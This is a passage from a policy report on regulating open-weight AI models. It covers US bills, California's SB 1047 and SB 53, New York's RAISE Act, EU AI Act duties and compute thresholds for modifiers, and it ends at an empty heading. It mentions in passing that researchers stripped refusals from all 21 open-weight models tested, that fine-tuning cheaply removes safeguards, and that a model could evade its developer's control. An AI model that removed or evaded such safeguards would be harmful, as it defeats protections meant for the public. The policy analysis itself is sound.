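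| Stage in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Introduced 3 December | Revised version of a July bill |
| Who evaluates models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Standard | Binding government safety standards | Approval under a licensing system | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power over release | Commerce Secretary can block it | No release without approval | Government can block dangerous models |

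For open weights, the most important difference between licensing and a power to block is whether a publisher can go ahead when the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, the publisher has to wait for an answer, but where the government only has a power to block, the publisher may normally go ahead without one. A regulator that reacts a week late can still order the developer of a closed model to switch it off, but by then thousands of people may have downloaded a copy of an open-weight model.

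A power to block publication can work for open weights if the law also requires the publisher to give notice and wait for a fixed period. Of the two bills that do not require a licence, the SAFE AI Act comes closer to this, because government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally or released it. They would probably know about a dangerous model long before its developer could upload it.

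#### Does uploading count as deployment?

These provisions protect the public from a dangerous open model only if publishing weights counts as releasing or deploying a model. The stated purpose of the FRONTIER Act's July text, as the U.S. House of Representatives printed it, is federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. In ordinary speech, deploying a model means offering it to customers. A company that only publishes the weights might argue that the people who run the model are deploying it.

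An earlier bill, proposed by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Biometric Update reports that the bill would prohibit deploying a covered model, "including open-source release", unless the developer complied. Any law meant to cover open weights should include a similar phrase, which is easy to add and would stop developers from arguing that releasing weights is not deployment.

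The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to a model's weights, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The theft of a dangerous model's weights would therefore count. This part of the definition would not apply if the company published the same weights, because the access would be authorised, even though many more people would have the model.

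#### Emergency powers and the calendar

Representative Jacobs described an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" when she announced the SAFE AI Act's outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also mentions civil penalties for violations. An emergency order is useful for open weights mainly before publication, because ordering the file taken down afterwards would only slow its spread.

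This makes the bill's timetable a problem. As Hashim and colleagues note, the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, they will match the cyber capability of December 2026's closed models by about the middle of 2027. The bill's regular testing would begin about a year later, even if Congress passed the bill at once. Until then, the Secretary could block a release but would not have routine test results to show which releases are dangerous. The bill should at least require publishers of the most capable models to give advance notice of releases from the day it becomes law.

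### When a government should block a release

To keep the power to block a release as narrow as Buytaert wants, a government should use it only when the possible harm is catastrophic, such as a pandemic or a long power outage, and there is good evidence that the particular release would make that harm substantially more likely. It could not block a model for helping people write convincing spam, because the harm is not severe enough, or for repeating what existing open models already explain about a pathogen, because the release would add too little risk.

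Anthropic suggested a more exact threshold in a draft bill it gave to members of Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

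Numbers like these help a company predict what a regulator will do. But the word "imminent" is badly suited to open weights. Someone may download a model today and find a way to misuse it next year, with better tools. Blocking the release would work only until the weights are published, when the attack is not yet imminent. A better test would be whether the release is likely to make a catastrophe substantially easier to cause during the years when people will probably use the weights.

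The draft's reporting rule has a similar gap. Independent evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department. A publisher that learned of the result could upload the weights during those 72 hours unless the law required it to wait.

Critics attacked the draft for other reasons. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

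#### Who has to prove what

A publisher that has to prove its model is safe will probably never succeed, because tests can reveal dangers but can't rule them all out. If the government has to prove that the model is dangerous, it needs access to the weights, the publisher's test results and enough time to run its own tests. A reasonable compromise is to require the publisher of a highly capable model to submit it with its worst-case tests, and to allow publication after a fixed period unless the government objects. To object, the government would have to show that both conditions were met and defend its evidence in court if the publisher appealed.

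A time limit on the review puts the public at some risk, since a regulator with too few experts may let a dangerous model through when time runs out. The law could allow one extension for a model that comes close to the threshold. An unlimited review would be worse, because a cautious official could ban a model by never finishing the review.

The regulator should also have options besides approving or refusing publication. It might forbid publication of the weights but let the company sell access through its own servers, where the company can monitor requests. The regulator should review its decision when circumstances change, for example when software companies have fixed the flaws that the model can exploit or when somebody else has published an equally capable model.

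### Releasing a model in stages

A publisher that widens access gradually can often learn more about its model and give others time to prepare. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It published the smallest version in February and three larger ones between May and November, looking for signs of misuse between releases. It reported no strong evidence of misuse before it released the largest. Two graduate students had meanwhile built and published a similar model, so the staged release delayed access by less than OpenAI had planned.

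OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, uploading a different size of model at each stage, and could not take back any of the uploads. The publisher of a current model can instead offer a different kind of access at each stage, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and can withdraw that access until it uploads the weights.

Early access through the publisher's servers shows how ordinary people use the model, which unexpected abilities they discover and which defences need work. A bank could check whether the model can get past its fraud controls, and a software company could start fixing flaws in its products. But these customers can't remove the model's refusals by changing its weights, so a month without incidents doesn't show what someone could do by modifying the model after publication.

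Giving the weights themselves to a limited group is much riskier. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them to the public about a week later. Early testers should therefore work on the publisher's servers where possible. Tests that need the weights should run on hardware that the publisher or the government controls.

Some supporters of open models worry that a temporary stage will become permanent, because a company earning income from paid access may keep finding reasons to wait. If a government requires staged release, it should limit the length of the stages and require the publisher to state beforehand what finding would make it stop. Small publishers also need help. A university, for example, may be able to upload a large model but not run it for thousands of outside testers, and a government laboratory could run it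 for them. Models far below the danger threshold do not need staged release.

### If publication moves abroad

The most common practical objection is that American restrictions would only shift publication to other countries. People would download Kimi K3 instead of an American model, the danger would remain, and the United States would lose influence over how developers build and test open models. Hedlin's case for American leadership relies partly on this concern.

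The objection is strong against a broad ban but weaker against a rule based on marginal risk. If a Chinese company has already published an equally dangerous model, an American release adds little risk, and the rule would normally allow it. The rule blocks a release only when the American model is much more dangerous than anything already available. In that case, foreign publishers have nothing comparable yet, so blocking the release gains at least the time they need to catch up. Based on the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the gap, that could be only months, but it may be enough time to fix the most serious flaws or stock a treatment.

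However, a regulator that always follows the most permissive country will see its standards fall, because whenever one foreign company publishes a dangerous model, every other company is allowed to publish something similar. This gives governments a reason to seek agreements with each other, and they have some common ground. Z.AI has accepted in writing, through the red lines in its framework, that some weights should stay private. The EU's rules on systemic risk also apply to foreign publishers that offer their models in Europe.

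Exempting open models from review doesn't clearly help American companies against Chinese ones either. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the exemption could boost Chinese open-source companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. That fear is legitimate, but a short review for a handful of very capable models would do little to strengthen closed companies, particularly if their models had to go through the same review.

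### Is publishing weights protected speech?

In the United States, a law that blocks publication must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would harm national security.

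The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals court panel held in 1999 that his source code was protected expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that source code is protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

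Publishers of weights can argue that they too are sharing information. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a publisher may want to contribute to that research or make a point about who should control AI. A licence requirement would let an official decide in advance whether they may publish the weights.

One reply is that weights are much less like speech than source code is. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody writes the 975 billion numbers in Inkling or can read them as an argument or an explanation. People download them mainly to run them. On this view, publishing weights is like handing out a machine, which a government can regulate if it is dangerous.

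The courts may well settle between these positions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for copying protected DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online. The order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Under this approach, a government must show that its rule serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A rule against publishing models that make mass killing substantially easier has a good chance of passing this test, but a rule requiring a licence for every open model would probably fail, since nearly all of them are harmless.

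The government has stopped publication on grounds of catastrophic danger before. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. The judge's order suggests that courts will take such a danger seriously, and the outcome shows that a ban quickly loses its purpose once the information is available elsewhere. Marginal risk would therefore matter in court, because a government that blocked a release while similar weights were already on Hugging Face would struggle to explain what the restriction achieved.

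Chinese companies that publish models from abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to download those models might be able to. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda, because the law burdened their right to receive it. But in 2025 the Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, largely because of concerns about data collection. A restriction based on evidence about security would therefore be easier to defend than one based on a model's political opinions.

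The review's procedure may matter as much as what it forbids. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban and carry the burden of proof there. Judges might not apply those rules to model weights, but a legislature can adopt them anyway. The framework the White House uses for closed models is secret, leaves its terms undefined and allows no appeal, so a similar one would be a poor basis for blocking the release of an open model.

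## Duties that continue after release

Some laws and bills require developers to shut models down, monitor them, report incidents and keep safeguards up to date after release. These duties suit a company that keeps the only copy on its own servers. Whether the publisher of an open-weight model can comply may depend on the law's wording, for example on whether "the model" includes copies on other people's computers.

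### California's shutdown duty

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed a shutdown duty on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training a model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every device in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The bill did not specify which person, so on a literal reading the duty could have reached every laptop with a copy. A developer was exempt only if it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, including any that later modification might bring out.

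The April version also required protections against "unsafe modification" of the model, with no exception for copies the developer had given away. The March version had required developers to keep re-evaluating their safeguards so that users could not remove or bypass them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). No publisher of open weights could have prevented users from doing so. Hossain and colleagues later removed the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

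The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, objected in an open letter that developers "no longer have control" of a model once a third party has downloaded it, so they could not shut down every derivative (THE Journal, *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024).

Legislators accepted the point and narrowed the shutdown requirement. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a forum post by a supporter of the bill, reproduces the first amendment to the bill, which limited the shutdown to devices held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster, and excluded models that people had obtained under a standard licence, without individual negotiation. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured the open-source community in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that downloaded models would not contain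 "an immutable kill switch". The version that the California Legislature passed in August required a developer to be able to stop only its training runs and the models and derivatives it controlled. For derivatives, the duty to report safety incidents also applied only to those the developer controlled.

Some critics seem to have missed the change. In August the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune (2024) that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community", because people would hesitate to build on programs that somebody might delete. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* pointed out that the duty covered only copies under the developer's control. An unsigned guide, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, also said the duty did not cover released copies held by other people.

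In *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, the lawyers Meyer and Tsang thought the meaning of "control" could remain unclear for public models. A publisher clearly controls a copy on servers it rents, but not one that a stranger downloaded under Apache 2.0. If a cloud company runs the model under a contract that lets the publisher withdraw it, a court might decide that the publisher controls that copy too. Meyer and Tsang also asked what would count as reasonable protection against unsafe modification when a publisher releases a model for people to modify.

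Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* quotes the law professor Mark Lemley as expecting a significant burden on open developers even after the amendments. He had some reason to expect this, because some duties in the final bill extended beyond copies the developer controlled. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of catastrophic harm and, when testing its model, had to consider what modified versions could do.

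*SB 1047 Is Weakened* objects that if a model is dangerous enough to need an off switch, the shutdown amendment doesn't make it any safer by excusing its publisher from having one. This is true, but neither would imposing a duty that nobody can perform. The final bill addressed the danger before release, by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A regulator could treat the missing off switch as part of that risk, which would count against releasing a very dangerous model but matter little for a harmless one.

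### What California and New York require instead

Newsom had other reasons besides the shutdown duty for rejecting SB 1047. According to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025), he argued that the bill would restrict all uses of the most advanced models and did not fit the pace of technological change. He then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that largely followed them. SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, the compulsory audits and the developer's liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

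*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. The FLOP total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By the rough estimate given earlier, Inkling's main run used about a ninth of the FLOP threshold, so the model is probably outside the law unless its later training used far more compute than the main run.

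SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so uploading weights plainly counts as deployment. Nearly everything the law then requires concerns the publisher's own conduct.

- Before or at release, every frontier developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large one must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.
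- A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year.
- It must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.
- Its framework must cover the security of "unreleased model weights", so this duty ends for a particular set of weights when the developer publishes them.

An open publisher can do all of this as well as a closed developer can, but incident reporting is more complicated. A frontier developer has to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Critical safety incidents include catastrophic harm involving one of the developer's models, and the definition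 has no exception for private copies.

The deadline starts when a publisher discovers an incident, so a publisher isn't in breach for failing to report an attack it never heard of. This is fair, but it could reward a publisher for not looking. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A publisher whose framework promised to search for incidents would have to do so. The state also accepts reports from the public, who may learn of an incident before the publisher does.

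Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and very similar duties, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services, disclose who owns them and help pay for the law's administration. An open publisher can register as easily as a closed one. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. Illinois has also enacted a similar law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

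Kill switch requirements may return. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul had said New York could also require a kill switch. If it does, the state will have to decide which copies the switch must stop, as California did.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The EU's continuing duties go further. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. The provider must also track serious incidents, report them without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

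Open models with systemic risk get no exemption from Article 55. The Act's recitals state that transparency and an open licence are not enough to justify one. Publishing the weights doesn't remove the capabilities that made such a model a concern.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will meet it. According to the recitals, this is especially important for models that a company plans to release openly, because measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out after release. A publisher can therefore expect the regulator's attention before release, while all of those measures are still available.

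#### How long the duties last

The Commission expects providers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's "entire lifecycle". Under its 2025 guidelines, the lifecycle begins with the main training run and includes any later development by the provider, before or after release. If Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling further and published the result, the new version would belong to the same lifecycle. The guidelines treat changes by other people separately.

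Publishing the weights doesn't end a provider's duties. But the model's lifecycle covers the provider's own work on it, and doesn't automatically include everything other people do to their copies. The provider still has to consider those copies, because Article 55 covers risks from the model's use. The provider can assess these risks without seeing each use, much as a drug company can study side effects without watching every patient.

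#### The Code of Practice

The AI Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show that it meets Article 55 in another way. Tse and colleagues note that the code's duties on serious incidents and cybersecurity also apply to openly licensed systemic-risk models.

The code suggests monitoring models after release through methods such as collecting user feedback, offering rewards for reporting flaws, and watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. An open publisher can use all of these, but only a company that runs the model itself can also examine records of how customers use it.

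The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company could gain time by not looking for incidents. The code reduces this advantage by asking companies to look for incidents in news reports, research and incident databases, and to tell product builders and users how to report them.

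The code's cybersecurity rules fit open weights best. The duty to protect a model's weights from theft lasts until the company securely deletes them or publishes them, since guarding a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing.

#### Enforcement

Since August, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model's weights are open, officials can begin an evaluation without asking the provider for access.

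The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A publisher could obey part of such an order by deleting its download page, closing its own service and asking large hosts to remove their copies. The Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a publisher that did everything possible should have a good defence. The Commission would do better to state in the order what the publisher must do, such as contact every host it knows of within two days.

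### What an open publisher can do about each duty

The answers differ sharply between the copies a publisher runs and the copies other people hold.

| Duty | On the publisher's own service | On other people's copies |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting the model down | Fully | Not at all, unless a host agrees to stop |
| Preventing unsafe modification | Mostly | Not at all |
| Monitoring use | Fully | Partly, through indirect signs |
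| Reporting serious incidents | Fully | Fully for those it learns of, but it will miss others |
| Correcting flaws | Fully | Partly, where people install the correction |
| Keeping the risk assessment up to date | Fully | Fully, as far as evidence is available |

#### Shutdown and modification

Disabling private copies of a model would need a different technology. Tse and colleagues describe early research on encrypted models that run, or accept changes, only after somebody authorises it. Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models. If it did, users would lose the independence that makes open weights attractive. Li's worry would become realistic, because a hospital that had built its records system around a model could lose access to the model whenever the publisher or a government chose.

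Tse and colleagues advise that, without such technology, the response to a released model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous has to come from the wider ecosystem. Hosts can remove the model, and the people it threatens can strengthen their defences. A law could require the publisher to warn both groups promptly.

#### Monitoring

Tse and colleagues suggest four substitutes for direct monitoring. The first is to learn from hosted versions of the model. If customers of a publisher's paid service keep trying to use the model for a new kind of fraud, people with private copies are probably trying it too. But someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, so this evidence will overrepresent careless and minor misuse.

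A publisher can also search sites such as Hugging Face for public derivatives of its model. It might find a version with the refusals removed, test what that version can do and ask the site to take it down. These searches cannot find versions that people keep private. They can also fail to identify which model a public version came from, because people who upload derivatives do not always keep the original's use restrictions.

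Fingerprints are identifying patterns in a model that can help an investigator work out which base model a modified version came from. Watermarking, a related method, puts a hidden signal in the text or images a model produces. Someone with the weights can remove either with some effort, and a fingerprint doesn't identify the person who used the model. Investigators may still learn from it which publisher to contact after an attack.

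The fourth substitute is a shared warning system. A host that discovers a dangerous derivative could alert publishers, other hosts and possible victims, who would otherwise each have to find it on their own. This seems the most useful of the four for a legislature to support, because it combines information from several parties. It needs an operator and rules on what companies may share about their customers.

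Tse and colleagues accept that these methods "do not close the visibility gap". A law can reasonably require a large publisher to review abuse on its own service, search for public derivatives and pass on warnings. It shouldn't require the publisher to know what happens on private machines. The publisher could try to find out only by adding software that reports back to it. A criminal would remove that software, and a hospital with confidential records could not accept it.

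#### Reports and corrections

A publisher can report every serious incident it knows about, but it may have little to report. When someone uses a private copy of a model in an attack, the publisher has no record of the requests, and the victim may not know which model the attacker used. The law should therefore accept an incomplete first report and let the authorities ask hosts and product builders for the rest. To discourage deliberate ignorance, it could require publishers to keep a public contact address for incident reports and hold them responsible for reporting incidents that a reasonable search would have found.

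Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few base models, an unresolved flaw can cause related failures in all of those products. A publisher should therefore release a corrected version, explain who needs it and contact the hosts and product builders it knows. It may have to delay publishing the details, because attackers could use a full description of the flaw to exploit the old copies.

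A publisher can keep its risk assessment up to date after release because it still has the weights and can test them again. It should retest the model as better tools appear. But a duty to retest every model forever would be too much, especially for a small publisher. The duty could end after a fixed period, or when much more capable open models have made the old one irrelevant to an attacker.

### Two laws adapted to open-source projects

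Legislators have faced the same problem with ordinary software. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, enacted in 2025, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but many versions of Linux, a free operating system, come from volunteers who have no central accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code to a larger system.

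*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how open-source developers persuaded legislators to revise the rules. The revised bill covers stand-alone operating systems and consumer applications, but not the components inside them. It also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach.

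Slater argues that duties should reflect what a developer knows and controls. The exclusion follows that principle only roughly, because it depends on the licence. A company that published an operating system under an open licence would be excluded even if it ran every user's account and could easily ask for their ages. The same wording would work badly for AI models. Inkling's licence lets people copy, redistribute and modify the model, so Thinking Machines Lab would be exempt even from duties it can perform, such as testing before release and reporting incidents.

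The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, offers a better model. It largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, as Slater notes. It also creates lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer. A steward must have a written policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in the software's development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The manufacturer that builds the software into a commercial product has fuller duties, and stewards do not face the Act's administrative fines. Most of the Act applies from December 2027.

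A steward has much the same role as Drupal's security team and doesn't have to find or repair every copy. A publisher of open weights could take on this role too, though a large company that profits from its model has a weaker case for exemption from fines than a charity does.

However, the steward's duties would achieve less for AI models than for conventional software. A company that runs its website on outdated software is usually the victim of any attack, so it has a strong reason to install the fix. A fraudster using an open-weight model has no such reason, because the victims are other people. These duties would therefore protect honest users of open-weight models from accidents and attacks but do little to stop deliberate misuse.

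## Duties on modifiers, hosts and product builders

If duties follow control, most of the duties that a publisher can no longer carry out after release fall to the people who modify the model, host it or build it into products, because they make decisions that the publisher can't. But they far outnumber publishers, many operate on a small scale and some are anonymous, so even a fair duty may achieve little.

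### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act recognises that people can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indication of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

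Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took to train. If they can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. The copyright policy and the public summary of training content have to cover only the data used in the modification. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risk.

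It can be unclear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's online service, because the customer supplies the data but the company holds the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding. A person who fine-tunes a downloaded copy is the only one who controls that copy's weights.

#### A worked example

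Suppose a publisher trains a model with 70 billion weights on about 14 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so this model takes 6 × 70 billion × 14 trillion, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

A company then fine-tunes all the weights on one billion tokens, a large dataset for a single firm. This takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times less than the threshold. At the chip prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, the fine-tuning costs about $1,400, while reaching the threshold would cost about $6.5 million.

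The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. Someone who fine-tunes the whole model reaches the threshold only after training on a third as many tokens as the publisher did, or about 4.7 trillion here.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Tokens needed to reach it with a 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original computing known (this example) | 2 × 10^24 | 4.7 trillion |
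| EU fallback, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion |
| EU fallback, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 | 71 trillion |

The model in the example is below the systemic-risk threshold, so under the fallback, a modifier who can't find out or estimate its training compute becomes a provider after 79 billion tokens, about 60 times sooner than one who can. This gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure, but it penalises them when the publisher doesn't disclose it. A publisher could prevent this by stating the figure when it releases the model.

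#### Computing as a measure of danger

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor indicator of how much danger the modification adds. The longest attacks in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used 305 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion. A third of the original training tokens would be about 600 times as many. Removing a model's refusals usually takes much less computing than those attacks. But a company that trained the example model on five trillion tokens of court decisions would become a provider even if the result were only a better legal assistant.

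Cheap changes can also make a model much more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of techniques for improving models that have already been trained. Most techniques raised test scores more than using five times as much computing power in training would have, and many raised them more than using twenty times as much. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some techniques, such as connecting a model to a program that lets it act as an agent, may need no further training.

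The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the threshold now. It calls the rule "primarily forward-looking", because modifiers are likely to use more computing over time, and says it may change its approach. A proportional threshold also treats large and small models alike, since the same fine-tuning data takes more computing on a larger model.

The Commission also argues, more persuasively, that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should take over. A publisher can foresee changes that take little compute, such as removing the refusals, which is a reason to make it test for them. But this doesn't explain why the person who removes the refusals should have no duty under the same rules.

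The one-third compute threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a modification that used less compute than that had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The guidelines would help modifiers by saying this and giving examples, since most readers will rely on the number.

#### Modifications below the threshold

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modified model when the modifier stays below the threshold. The law firm interprets this to mean that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. It adds that the guidelines don't specify whether several small modifications by the same company count together. The same uncertainty could arise when five people modify a model in turn, each adding a tenth of the original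 computing.

Orrick advises providers to protect themselves by contract, for example by requiring customers to report modifications promptly, accept audits and pay for any fines they cause. A company with fifty commercial customers can do this, but a publisher of open weights doesn't know who modifies its model, and it could lose the EU's open-source exemption if it strictly limited modification. Under the control principle, the publisher shouldn't have to keep records of changes that strangers make.

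California's SB 1047 also used a compute threshold to decide when a fine-tuned model became the modifier's responsibility. In the version the legislature passed, this happened when the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so for the smallest of these, the threshold was close to a third of the original training compute. California's threshold was the same for every covered model, whereas the EU's rises in proportion to the original model's training compute.

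The $10 million condition would have made little difference at first, because 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $100 million at the chip prices used above. It would have started to protect smaller companies only once computing became about ten times cheaper. Below the threshold, only the original developer had duties, so SB 1047 also gave none to the person who cheaply removed a safeguard.

### A test based on safeguards

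Williams and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with risky modifications. One is for a legislature to regulate modifiers directly, which would let a regulator act against whoever made the dangerous change. But Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. No regulator could examine them all, and start-ups that couldn't afford to comply might ignore the rules or shut down.

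A legislature could instead require the original developer to prevent risky changes, for example by checking customers' identities, limiting fine-tuning or revoking access. This would leave regulators fewer companies to supervise. However, Williams and colleagues concede that many such duties would be impractical for open models. A regulator might also have no power over the modifier, and a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company to do.

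The third option is to publish voluntary guidance and clarify how liability law applies, without passing new rules. This costs little and can help honest modifiers, but it gives dishonest ones little reason to change.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, and regulating modifiers only if these are not enough. They acknowledge that there are surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

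One proposed test for deciding which modifiers to regulate applies only if the original model is already regulated. A modifier would have duties after knowingly making a significant change to the model's safeguards, or if there were other reasons to think the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability in a dangerous field, or the use of a lot of computing power. The modifier would have to register with an authority, describe the changes and their purpose, and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that new measures had reduced it. Models that the original developer had shown to be safe even without safeguards could be exempt.

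This test suits open weights much better than the one-third rule. The company that spends $6.5 million on court decisions might have to explain itself, but could easily show that the model was harmless. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars removing the refusals from a highly capable model would have to register. A security firm that removed them to test its clients' networks would also have to register, which seems a tolerable burden for such a firm.

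The test would miss some accidental changes, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals without the modifier noticing, and a modifier who never checks hasn't knowingly altered anything. A company that offers a modified version of a regulated model to the public could therefore also be required to rerun the publisher's refusal tests. This would be inexpensive if the publisher released the tests with the weights.

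A duty to register model versions whose safeguards have been removed could be useful even though criminals won't register. A regulator would only have to prove that someone had posted such a version without registering it, not that anyone had used it to cause harm. Download sites could also ask for a registration number before accepting one.

### What hosts can check and remove

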